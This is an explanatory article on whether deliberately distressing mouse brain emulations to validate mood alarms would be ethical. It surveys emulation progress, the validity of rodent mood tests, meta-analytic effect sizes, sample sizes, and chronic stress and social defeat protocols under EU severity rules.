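# The ethics of inducing chronic stress and despair in brain emulations to validate mood tests

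## Brain emulations and the animal tests of mood

A brain emulation is a running computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's behavior by reproducing its internal dynamics at some level of detail. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain, but several groups are working toward a mouse's, largely for medical reasons. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, argued in May 2026 that digital brains would let scientists study neuropsychiatric disorders and test drugs in countless virtual experiments. A mouse emulation good enough for this might also be able to fall into something like a low mood, and the people running it would want to know when it had.

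Suppose a team has a copy of a mouse brain running in a simulated body. The team plans to run many copies for months and wants an alarm that goes off when one of them sinks into a low mood, but it first has to check that the alarm works. Researchers who work with living mice check a mood test by making some mice miserable, for instance with weeks of unpredictable stress or repeated attacks by a larger mouse, and then seeing whether the test distinguishes those mice from the ones they left alone. Checking the alarm the same way would mean making some copies miserable on purpose. Should the team do that, and if not, how else could it come to trust the alarm?

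No one has run such an experiment on an emulation, so claims about distress in emulations rest on argument rather than on findings like those from stressed mice and rats.

### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition of emulation comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts it. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal process at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

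Evidence from real mice can support a mood alarm for a model only if the model's score drops for the same reason a mouse's does. A program trained on thousands of hours of video of stressed mice would choose sugar water less often because the mice in the videos did, so a low score on a sugar test would show only that the training had worked.

Because "a chosen level of detail" can mean many things, Zanichelli and colleagues also define a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. The companion site to their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the requirements: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map down to single synapses, diverse cell types, neurons modeled at least as points that add up their inputs and fire, and timing fine enough to follow individual spikes. Meeting these requirements does not make a model accurate. Accuracy is judged separately, by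 comparing the model with recordings from the living brain.

That list leaves out plasticity, the lasting change of synapses with experience, and neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond. Someone studying mood would look at these first, since most antidepressants act on neuromodulators and weeks of stress change synapses. So a model could qualify as a minimal emulation of a mouse and quite possibly be unable to have moods.

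### Worm, fish, fly and mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues compare progress across the animals that researchers study most.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, for about ten animals | about half | reproduce basic behaviors in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain | reproduce some eye movements and the response to a moving scene |
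| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for adults | tens of thousands | predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million, in the cortex | imitate patches of cortex |

The worm's wiring has been known for decades, but its emulation is less complete than the table might suggest. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) says that a leading worm model covers one specific kind of behavior and falls short of a digital twin of the whole nervous system. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, said in December 2025 that no validated working model exists of any brain, even one of a few hundred neurons. According to the Allen Institute, scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years.

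### The virtual fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks across a sandy arena toward food, stops to clean its antennae, then walks on and eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the post and disputes it.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes how the simulated brain and body are connected. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when it crosses a threshold. The body is a separate published model with 87 joints, which moves under simulated physics. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the arena, such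 as sugar under a leg or virtual dust on an antenna, into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the legs and wings. One type sets forward speed, two set turning, and others trigger grooming. Controllers convert these signals into steps and strokes of the legs. Eon's team adapted them from existing controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

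The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects to that last stage, arguing that the walking and grooming come from the pre-programmed body, with the brain model acting as a switch. A random number generator plugged into the same body could also look like a fly, especially since the arena may offer only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wants emulations judged by comparing the model's internal activity with that of living flies, rather than by whether the fly reaches the banana.

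The two sides hardly differ on the facts. Eon concedes that the controllers are trained, that the visual input is for now somewhat "decorative", and that the result does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's behavior. The foundation is right that the video is not evidence that the wiring can produce walking. But that doesn't mean the wiring did nothing, since the signals to groom or feed passed through it.

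Later in 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues addressed the same problem with better controls in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated a wiring map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, and let leg motor neurons set the gait through a fixed rule. Twenty simulated flies reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. The flies reached 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses off. The shuffling result looks like a good answer to the random-generator objection, because the body stayed the same and only the wiring changed.

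Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that loop and judged it less favorably. A hand-written steering rule produced the navigation, and the network contributed only one number, the balance between approach and avoidance. Shuffling the wiring disrupted that number and therefore the steering, so the wiring had a real but limited effect. In Muñoz Arias's own experiments, which used maps of a male and a female fly, the wiring by itself extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on a leg joint, but it did not hold the body up or walk on six legs.

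The dispute matters for mood tests because they measure what a body does. If a trained controller produces a mouse emulation's swimming, the time it spends floating may reflect the controller rather than the brain model. Eon's list of omissions raises a second problem. Mood is a state that changes how an animal responds to the same input, as hunger, arousal, recent experience and hormones do in living flies, and the model includes almost none of these influences.

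After Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete map of a male fly's central nervous system in September 2026, hobbyists connected it to video games and trading bots, and one Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Mineault also states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Code alone does not answer what would make it wrong to distress an emulation.

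### Toward a mouse

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon said in March it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The public record gives little reason to expect that. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran the largest detailed mouse model on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It covers the whole cortex at rest, but its wiring comes from databases of cell types and connections rather than from tracing the brain of any one mouse. It also leaves out deeper regions that fear and the stress response depend on, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus.

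*Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) is a position paper that proposes a mouse twin with muscles, touch and a much simplified nervous system, but nothing is running yet. A research roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), calls a coarse-grained twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years. A twin that coarse might learn and behave yet fall short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set.

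The obstacle to emulating a mouse brain is a lack of data, not computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model with simple neurons needs one or two terabytes of memory, but the mapping projects now under way aim to cover only ten cubic millimeters, 2 to 3% of the brain. Networks as large as a human brain can already be simulated without such data. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes one that runs on a Chinese supercomputer, a spiking network wired from scans that show bundles of fibers but not single connections. It has no plasticity, because there is too little biological evidence to set it across a whole brain. Nothing that happened to the network could therefore lastingly change its synapses, which rules out at least one of the ways weeks of stress change an animal.

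### Mood, and how researchers test for it

Mood is a lasting positive or negative emotional state, not tied to one event, that affects how a subject responds to many things. An emotion in the narrower sense is brief and directed at something specific. For example, a mouse freezes when a shadow passes over it, and a minute later it is eating again. A mouse in a low mood may respond differently to food, strangers and odd noises for days or weeks.

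An alarm for low mood is much harder to check than one for fear. One loud noise will frighten a mouse, but lowering its mood takes days or weeks of bad treatment, and the low mood has to last long enough for someone to measure it.

Researchers often use three tests. In the judgment bias test, they teach an animal that one cue, for example a high tone, signals food and that a low tone signals something unpleasant. Then they play a tone in between. The animal may respond as if the tone signaled food, and researchers interpret a tendency to do so as a sign of better mood.

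In the sugar preference test, an animal gets one bottle of plain water and one of sweetened water, and researchers measure how much it drinks from each. Healthy rats and mice prefer the sweetened water, so researchers treat a falling preference as a sign of anhedonia, a reduced interest in or pleasure from rewards, which is also a core symptom of depression in people.

In the forced swim test, a researcher places a rat or mouse in a container of water it cannot escape and times how long it floats without struggling. Researchers originally interpreted the floating as "behavioral despair", meaning that the animal had given up hope, but many now reject that interpretation.

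Each of these tests measures a behavior and infers a mood from it. Validating a test means gathering evidence that this inference holds. Deliberately lowering some animals' mood to see whether their scores change is only one of several ways to do that. A team with an emulation could try to infer mood from the emulation's neural activity instead, but it would need to learn which patterns of activity go with low mood, and that inference would need validation too.

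### Replacement, reduction, refinement and severity

Animal researchers have three principles for deciding when such a check is acceptable. The zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch set them out in 1959 in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Replacement means using no animals where another method would answer the question. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same information. Refinement means causing less harm to the animals that researchers still use.

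Scientists normally count a computer model as replacement, and for today's models that seems right. A mouse emulation capable of distress would not fit so easily, because the experiment would still hurt a subject. Cheap copying would also remove most of a laboratory's financial incentive for reduction, since it would no longer have to buy, house and feed each mouse.

Severity is the graded level of pain, distress or lasting harm that a procedure causes. European Union law classes procedures as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", the last for animals that researchers anesthetize before the procedure and never let wake. The class depends on what an individual animal goes through, so halving the number of mice in a severe experiment leaves it severe. The law protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses but does not mention software, so a team in Europe that wanted to stress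 a hundred copies of an emulated mouse brain for a month would not have to assign the work a severity class.

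## What it takes to validate a mood test

A company can check a pregnancy test on women whose pregnancy an ultrasound scan has confirmed, but researchers checking a mood test on rats have no equivalent of the scan. Psychiatrists diagnose depression largely from what their patients report. A rat can't report anything, and neither could an emulated mouse. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals*, a July 2026 review, concludes that nobody has yet established an accurate way to identify emotional pain in animals.

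Researchers compare groups, presuming that the animals they have stressed are in a lower mood than the ones they left alone. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, describe establishing a "ground truth" about the animal's state as a major challenge for any study of animal emotion. Researchers use their presumption in place of that ground truth, so the validation can be no better than the presumption.

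*Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) separates two things that are often both called "animal models." A model in the strict sense is a procedure that changes the animal, such as weeks of unpredictable stress, while a behavioral test only measures something, such as how much sugar water the animal drinks. The alarm that the emulation team wants is a test, but validating it by the usual method also requires a model, which is the part that causes suffering.

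### Predictive, face and construct validity

Most researchers judge animal models of depression by criteria from *The validity of animal models of depression* (Willner, 1984), which sorted 18 models by three kinds of validity.

A model has predictive validity if it responds to treatments that help depressed patients, doesn't respond to treatments that don't, and ranks drugs by strength roughly as doctors would. One model that Willner reviewed uses laboratory rats that kill mice. The behavior has no obvious connection with sadness, but the antidepressant imipramine stops it, so the model could be a useful screen for new drugs even if nobody knows why it works. But in one study only four of ten antidepressants stopped the killing at doses clearly below those that impaired the rats' movement, and stimulants and some antihistamines stopped it too. Willner rated the model's predictive validity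 as moderate.

Face validity is how closely a model resembles the disorder it represents. In Martin Seligman's experiments on "learned helplessness", dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later put up with shocks they could have escaped. van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, reviews Willner's assessment of this model. Helpless animals show many signs that resemble symptoms of depression, which supports the model's face validity. But helplessness is also associated with other psychiatric disorders, so the resemblance is not specific to depression.

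Construct validity concerns the theory behind the model, specifically whether the same cause produces the behavior in the animal and in the person through the same process. The psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues separated infant monkeys from their mothers. The infants screeched and scampered about, then became inactive, much as human infants do after losing contact with their mothers, so both the cause and the symptoms match. The model's weakness, as Willner noted, is that researchers do not agree on how an infant's reaction to separation relates to depression in adults.

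Researchers now apply these criteria to tests as well as models. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, say that a mood test has predictive validity if drugs that alter people's emotional state shift the score in the expected direction, and construct validity if it measures precisely what researchers claim it measures. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, expanded Willner's list to five main criteria, but *Logical fallacies in animal model research* (2017) notes that the field has no universally accepted standard for calling a model valid.

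For an emulation, face validity is worth the least, since a program trained on videos of stressed mice would have plenty of it.

### The judgment bias test, step by step

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information unfavorably. In 2004 Harding and colleagues asked whether rats in a low mood do the same. *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents* (Hales, Stuart and colleagues, 2014) describes theirs as the first study of this kind of bias in animals.

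They first trained rats to press a lever for a food pellet when one tone played, and to avoid 30 seconds of white noise by leaving the lever alone when another tone played. Training continued until the rats responded correctly to each tone more than half the time on three consecutive days.

The researchers then split the rats into two groups. One stayed in its usual housing, while the other moved to unpredictable housing, where something unpleasant happened at random times, up to twice a day. The researchers might tilt the cage, dampen the bedding, put in a strange rat or temporarily reverse day and night. They chose this treatment because earlier work had found that it produces signs of a mild depression-like state in rats.

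After nine days the researchers started playing tones of in-between pitch, which brought neither food nor noise. A rat that presses the lever promptly at such a tone is acting as if it expects food. The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press, both at the food tone and at the in-between tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, though that difference was not statistically significant. They showed no sign of expecting the noise more. Judging from the published statistics, only nine rats took part.

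Harding and colleagues checked some more mundane explanations. The two groups ate at the same speed, were similarly active, gained similar amounts of weight and drank similar amounts of sugar water. The design still has a weakness, because a tired or distracted rat also fails to press. Later teams therefore gave rats two levers, one to get food and one to avoid a mild shock, so that a pessimistic rat also has to press a lever.

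Results since then have been mixed. According to the 2014 review by Hales and colleagues, one group tried unpredictable housing with a test that required an active choice and found no effect. Another found that repeated attacks by other rats made the victims more pessimistic. A third found that rats stressed as juveniles made more optimistic choices.

### What the pooled studies found

Two meta-analyses, which pool results across studies, appeared in 2020. Both express each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive effect size means that the animals presumed to feel better behaved more optimistically.

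Lagisz and colleagues reviewed non-drug treatments, mostly stress and improved housing. Their analysis included 459 effect sizes from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. The average effect size was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.37. About 76% of the variation among results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

An average of 0.20 shows that the test works in the expected direction, but little more. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal picked at random from the better-treated group will look more optimistic than one picked from the worse-treated group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That can be good enough for comparing housing conditions across large groups of animals, but it is nearly useless for an alarm that has to flag one particular copy.

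The average probably understates how well the test detects mood, because it includes the two training tones, where mood should make little difference. When Lagisz and colleagues kept only the cue with the largest effect in the same direction as the average from each comparison, the average rose to 0.6. But choosing the largest effect after seeing the results inflates the average. In 71% of comparisons the largest effect, in either direction, was at a cue other than the midpoint, so a team could not safely choose a cue in advance.

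Better methods seem to help. Tests that required an active choice had an average effect size of 0.43, against 0.15 for tests where the animal either acted or held back, but the difference fell just short of significance. Together, the features that looked important explained just 7% or so of the variation in effect sizes. Only 113 of the 459 effect sizes came from studies that reported keeping testers unaware of each animal's treatment.

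Neville and colleagues pooled the drug studies, which gave 557 effect sizes from 20 articles and covered 27 drugs and five species, mostly rats. The average effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.53, so the data were compatible with no effect. Variability was higher still, at about 90%. Drugs that act on the adrenergic system, such as the antidepressant reboxetine, had pushed results the wrong way by making animals more pessimistic. Without them, the average rose to 0.40, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.74.

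They made that decision after seeing the results, so the 0.40 deserves less trust than a figure from an analysis planned beforehand. The decision was defensible, because the evidence on how these drugs affect mood is contradictory and the animals had received single doses rather than weeks of treatment. They also found that drugs expected to worsen an animal's state moved scores more than drugs expected to improve it. If that holds up, it will be harder to validate the test without making the subjects feel worse.

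### Short stress and long stress in the same rats

Hales, Robinson and Houghton (2016), in *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, tried several ways of lowering mood on one set of 16 male rats. They removed punishment from the task. After one tone, a particular lever delivered four food pellets, and after another tone, a second lever delivered one. They measured how often the rats chose the four-pellet lever when they heard a tone halfway between the two.

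Confining the rats in a restraint tube for 15 minutes just before the test made no difference in the eleven rats whose data were usable. But injections of FG7142, a drug that causes anxiety, made the ten rats in that comparison choose the big reward less often at the halfway tone, at both doses.

For the long-term experiment, Hales and colleagues divided the rats into two groups of eight. For three weeks, one group lived alone in bare cages and went into the restraint tube five days a week. Three rats in each group then failed to stay accurate on the task, leaving five in each. Relative to their own baselines, the stressed rats became more pessimistic than the controls. The shift seemed to take about a week to appear and was still present three weeks after the stress ended. The raw percentage of choices showed no clear effect, so the finding depends on measuring each rat against its own baseline.

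If the shift reflects mood, the rats' low mood continued after the procedure for at least as long as the procedure had lasted. Anyone adding up the harm of such an experiment would have to count those weeks too.

### The circle

Researchers believe that chronic stress lowers mood partly because stressed animals score worse on mood tests, and they trust the tests partly for the same reason. Hales and colleagues acknowledge this circularity in their 2014 review, noting that researchers often use tests of depression-like behavior to show that an animal model has worked.

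Harding and colleagues' study shows this circularity. They cited the same two papers for the depressing effect of unpredictable housing and for the sugar-water measure. Their rats drank as much sugar water in unpredictable housing as in normal housing, so they concluded that a loss of pleasure did not explain the slower lever presses. The result could equally mean that the housing had not lowered the rats' mood, and that they pressed slowly for some other reason. Or the sugar measure may have missed a real effect, which is likely enough with nine rats. The experiment could not distinguish among these explanations.

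The restraint tube result is ambiguous in the same way. Hales and colleagues concluded that 15 minutes of restraint did not cause a measurable negative state. Someone with less faith in the test could conclude that the rats felt awful and the test failed to detect it. With reboxetine, the test result conflicted with the drug's reputation, and Neville and colleagues rejected the drug rather than the test.

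Even the meta-analysis of stress and housing studies has this problem. To decide which group in each study was worse off, Lagisz and colleagues used the original researchers' expectation whenever they had stated one. Strictly, then, the average of 0.20 measures how well the test agrees with researchers' expectations about which animals feel worse. Those expectations are often sensible, but they are not observations of mood.

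A team working with emulations would also have to assume that a treatment that lowers a living mouse's mood lowers the emulation's mood too. A failed test could mean that the emulation has no moods.

### Ways out of the circle

Some evidence that a treatment is bad for an animal doesn't depend on mood tests, such as the animal working to escape it. As a fallback rule, Lagisz and colleagues counted a treatment as the worse one if the animal was known to avoid it. This avoids circular reasoning when the question is whether an animal dislikes a treatment, but it doesn't quite show that the treatment worsens the animal's mood, because an animal can hate a damp cage while it's there and be fine an hour later.

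Another reply is that different measures converge. If a stressed animal loses interest in sugar water, becomes pessimistic about ambiguous tones, neglects its coat and shows altered stress hormones, a single lasting low mood would explain all of these changes. Some of these measures do converge. *Cognitive Bias Under Adverse and Rewarding Conditions*, a review of 20 rodent studies by Nguyen, Guo and Homberg (2020), found that stressed animals generally made fewer positive responses. In some of the same studies, stress also reduced the animals' sugar intake or preference.

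Agreement between mood tests is stronger evidence when the tests are independent, and these are probably less independent than they look. Most judgment bias tests reward the animal with food, and sugar water is also food, so a rat that had only lost some of its appetite would score badly on both kinds of test. Agreement between a behavioral test and a hormone level would be stronger evidence, but Lagisz and colleagues leave that comparison to future studies. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) raises the possibility that an experience might shift the whole curve relating an animal's responses to the cues. The animal would then look optimistic or pessimistic at the in-between cues even without a change in mood.

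Drugs provide independent evidence for validating a mood test, since people can say whether a drug made them feel better or more anxious. It is harder to infer from those reports how the drug makes a rat feel. Neville and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the drugs changed the animals' emotions, or that a change in emotion caused the change in bias. A drug can also alter attention, or how much an animal values food. Larger differences in dose even went with slightly smaller effects, whereas a test that tracks a drug's effect on mood should show larger ones.

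The most persuasive evidence comes from giving people the same test, because people can say how they feel, which gives researchers something to check the results against. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (Sabherwal, Peña et al., 2026) describes a version in which one tone signals a chance to win money and another signals an unpleasant sound to avoid. At the most ambiguous tone, people who reported more anxiety were more likely to choose avoidance. In a version with large and small rewards, people with mood or anxiety disorders chose the large reward less often at the middle tone. Neither comparison required inducing anxiety or depression in the participants.

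In people, though, the link with anxiety held after the researchers adjusted for depressed mood, which suggests that the test may pick up anxiety more than the low mood the emulation team is worried about. The human evidence supports the rat test only if rats and people reach their choices in a similar way.

Together these replies make the validation less circular. Avoidance, drugs and human reports each link the tests to outside evidence, and all three would be unlikely to point roughly the same way by accident. They support a modest claim about groups, that animals in worse conditions tend to behave more pessimistically, probably because they feel worse. They don't support reading one animal's score as its mood. They support less for an emulation, because drug evidence requires a copy in which the drugs have something to act on, and a minimal emulation with no serotonin or dopamine couldn't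 provide it.

### Why a weak test needs more distressed subjects

Effect size also determines how many subjects a validation experiment needs. Suppose we compare two independent groups of *n* subjects each and measure everything in standard deviations, so that the true difference between the groups is the effect size *d*. The difference between the group averages will vary from one experiment to the next with a standard error of √(2/*n*).

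An observed difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 15.7/*d*², usually rounded to 16/*d*².

| Effect size | Subjects per group | Where an effect of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
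| 1.0 | 16 | a very strong test |
| 0.6 | 44 | stress and housing studies, each at its most favorable cue |
| 0.5 | 64 | a "medium" effect |
| 0.4 | 100 | drug studies, without the adrenergic drugs |
| 0.3 | 178 | between "small" and "medium" |
| 0.2 | 400 | stress and housing studies, all cues |

To validate a test with an effect size of 1, researchers must distress about 16 subjects. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a test with an effect size of 0.5 needs four times as many, or 64. Each study also needs an equal number of controls, who are not distressed.

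Lagisz and colleagues give lower figures, at least 50 animals per group for an effect size of 0.4 and 13 for 0.8. Those numbers are right for comparing a single group with a fixed value. Comparing two independent groups takes about twice as many animals in each group.

Most published experiments are much smaller than this. Of the 20 rodent studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, one reported a calculation of how many animals it needed. With five rats per group, as in the chronic stress experiment by Hales and colleagues, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 1.8 or larger. A small experiment distresses fewer animals at first, but if it is too small to give an answer, their distress achieves very little and someone will probably run the experiment again.

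Another way to get a clear result from a weak test is to make the treatment harsher. Lagisz and colleagues suggest that many treatments in their studies were rather mild, and that some may not have changed the animals' mood at all. Harsher treatment might well produce a larger effect. The experiment would then need fewer subjects under the formula, but each would suffer more.

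## Chronic unpredictable stress and social defeat

Researchers who want to lower a rodent's mood for weeks usually use one of two procedures. Chronic unpredictable stress exposes the animal to various unpleasant events in an order it cannot predict. Social defeat puts it in with a larger, aggressive animal day after day. A team validating a mood alarm for mouse emulations in the standard way would probably start from one of these.

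### A six-week schedule

The first version of unpredictable stress was harsh. According to *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, R. Katz exposed rats for three weeks in 1982 to electric shocks, swims in 4 °C water, 40 °C heat, shaking, food and water deprivation, and reversals of day and night. The rats then drank less sugar water. Later researchers dropped the most severe stressors, and many now call the procedure "chronic mild stress".

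Shi, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Ginsenoside Rh2 administration produces crucial antidepressant‐like effects*, used a fairly typical modern schedule to test a ginseng compound. Their mice went through these stressors in random order for 42 days:

| Stressor | Duration |
|---|---|
| No food, or no water | 23 hours |
| Cage tilted at 45 degrees | 17 hours |
| Lights left on | overnight |
| Soiled cage | 5 hours |
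| Restraint | 2 hours |
| Cage shaking | 15 minutes |
| Tail pinching | 2 minutes |

Before the six-hour sugar preference test, the researchers gave the mice a day to get used to sugar water and then withheld all food and drink for 18 hours. The stressed mice had a lower preference for sugar water than the unstressed ones, which researchers in this field take to mean that the stress schedule has worked. Withholding water is also one of the stressors in that schedule.

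### Three schedules in one laboratory

Laboratories choose their own stressors, so it is hard to tell from the literature what makes a schedule work. Erkizia-Santamaría, Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of multiple chronic unpredictable mild stress paradigms in mice*, compared three schedules in one facility, with the same staff and the same strain of male mice. The mildest used one stressor a day and the middle one used three, both for 28 days. The harshest used three or four a day for 42 days. The stressed mice on the harshest schedule also lived alone, while their controls lived in groups.

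The mildest schedule did not change the mice's weight gain or their scores on tests of depression-like behavior, but their adrenal glands, which make stress hormones, grew slightly. The middle schedule slowed weight gain a little and made the mice float longer in the forced swim test, but did not clearly lower their preference for sugar water. Only the harshest schedule clearly lowered that preference. Mice on it also built worse nests, avoided open spaces more, and weighed less than their controls from the third week on.

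The researchers concluded that longer stress, more intense stress and isolation together produce stronger effects. They acknowledged that they could not say how much each factor contributed, because the harshest schedule changed all three at once.

The sugar results are also statistically uncertain. On the middle schedule, the gap between stressed and control mice works out at about half a standard deviation. An experiment with 12 mice per group has roughly a one in five chance of detecting a true effect that size, so the schedule may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. On the harshest schedule the gap was large, about 1.1 standard deviations. But the researchers discarded control mice that showed too little preference for sugar at the final test and kept stressed mice that did the same, which probably made the gap look somewhat bigger than it was.

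### Ten days of attacks

Social defeat works because a male mouse will attack a strange male that enters its cage. According to *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, the aggressor is typically a retired breeding male, older and larger than the test mouse, that researchers have selected for its aggression.

In the protocol from *Mitochondrial CISD1 Modulates Microglial Metabolic Reprogramming to Drive Stress Susceptibility in Mice*, each mouse spent five to ten minutes a day with an aggressor, a different one each day for ten days. After each fight, the researchers left the two animals in the same cage, separated by a perforated plastic barrier, so the defeated mouse could see, hear and smell its attacker until the next day. Control mice lived in pairs in the same kind of divided cage and were not attacked.

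On day 11 the mouse takes a social interaction test. *Comparison of R-ketamine and rapastinel antidepressant effects in the social defeat stress* describes a version in which the mouse spends two and a half minutes in a box with an empty wire cage at one end, then another two and a half minutes with an unfamiliar aggressor inside the cage. Researchers time how long the mouse stays near the cage in each session and divide the second time by the first. They label a mouse with a ratio below 1 "susceptible" and the others "resilient" or "unsusceptible".

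The labels divide mice sharply, but the ratio varies continuously, and a mouse at 0.95 probably differs little from one at 1.05. A low ratio is also not clearly a sign of low mood, since fear or ordinary learning would explain why a mouse that has lost ten fights with large male mice avoids another one.

A high ratio doesn't show that the mouse is fine either. In *Reduced fucosylation in the distal intestinal epithelium of mice*, 22 of 30 defeated mice counted as resilient, yet the defeated mice as a group spent less time than controls on the exposed arms of a raised maze, a common sign of anxiety. *Encore*, a review of these models, reports that resilient mice mostly behave like unstressed ones but differ from them in brain anatomy and physiology.

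### Injuries, weight, hormones and activity

Social defeat injures some mice. *Chronic social defeat stress induces meningeal neutrophilia via type I interferon signaling* describes the usual precautions. The researchers trimmed the aggressors' front teeth every week, shaved the test mice at the end to look for wounds, scored the wounds from 1 to 10, and excluded any mouse with a 10. Wounds also confound the data. *Decoding microglia responses to psychosocial stress reveals blood-brain barrier breakdown* points out that a bite alone can activate the immune system and enlarge the spleen. Researchers can keep physical damage low. In *Treatment with HC-070, a potent inhibitor of TRPC4 and TRPC5*, they trimmed teeth and stopped each fight after 60 seconds of actual attack, and no mouse fell below 95% of its starting weight in 15 days of defeat.

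Unpredictable stress leaves fewer visible marks. According to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, seven to nine weeks of it raise levels of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents, and shrink the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and regulating stress.

Changes in how much an animal moves are another possible sign of distress. *Activity as a readout parameter for neurobehavioral research and severity assessment* (Pérez-Pérez, Maihöfner and colleagues, 2026) combines 23 German datasets on surgery, disease models and stress procedures in mice and rats. After surgery, rats covered less ground in an open arena, by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The stress procedures were too few to pool. Restraining mice for an hour a day reduced their wheel running. Rats moved less after forced swimming than before, but no less than rats that had not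 swum.

Pérez-Pérez and colleagues cite earlier reports that activity also drops after unpredictable stress and social defeat. But in a study by Erkizia-Santamaría and colleagues, mice on the middle and harshest stress schedules covered more ground in an open arena than controls did. Several of the disease models that Pérez-Pérez and colleagues analyzed also made animals more active. Activity may show that something has changed, but whether it rises or falls is a poor guide to how the animal feels.

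Their comparison of methods is more worrying for anyone who relies on staff to notice distress. In rats recovering from partial liver removal, the standard staff checklist did no better than chance at identifying the animals whose implanted sensors showed reduced activity. The researchers suggest that rodents, as prey animals, hide weakness when watched.

Researchers know less about how long the effects last. Rats that Hales and colleagues stressed for three weeks kept making pessimistic choices for at least three more weeks. Other measures recover faster, at least after milder stress.

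### How severe is it?

Mallien, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Severity Assessment of Genetic, Stress-Based, and Pharmacological Mouse Models of Depression*, tried to measure severity instead of guessing it. They compared mice restrained for an hour a day for 18 days, mice that drank corticosterone in their water for 18 days, and mice bred without a gene for one type of brain receptor. Their severity score combined body weight, stress hormone traces in droppings, and burrowing, which healthy mice do readily.

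Corticosterone had the worst effects. The researchers had planned to give it for 21 days but stopped at 18, after two females deteriorated so badly that they had to be killed. Restraint hardly changed the score, but it cut the mice's preference for sweetened water by about 21 percentage points in males and 14 in females. Once the restraint stopped, the females recovered fully and the males only partly.

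Mallien and colleagues conclude that restraint is the kinder model because it produces anhedonia at a lower overall burden. That conclusion depends on giving the body measures more weight than the sweet-water result. Yet they interpret the loss of preference for sweet water as a sign of strong emotional burden. If they are right, the severity score missed the harm the procedure is meant to cause. Another weakness of the score is that normal siblings of the genetically altered mice scored about as badly as the altered mice, apparently because many of the animals didn't burrow much.

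Neither unpredictable stress nor social defeat was in the comparison, so their place in the ranking is unknown. *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) mentions neither procedure. It requires each case to be judged by the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after researchers have refined the procedure as far as they appropriately can. A procedure is classed as severe if it causes severe distress or long-lasting moderate distress. If a six-week schedule keeps a mouse moderately distressed throughout, it therefore counts as severe, even though each stressor looks minor.

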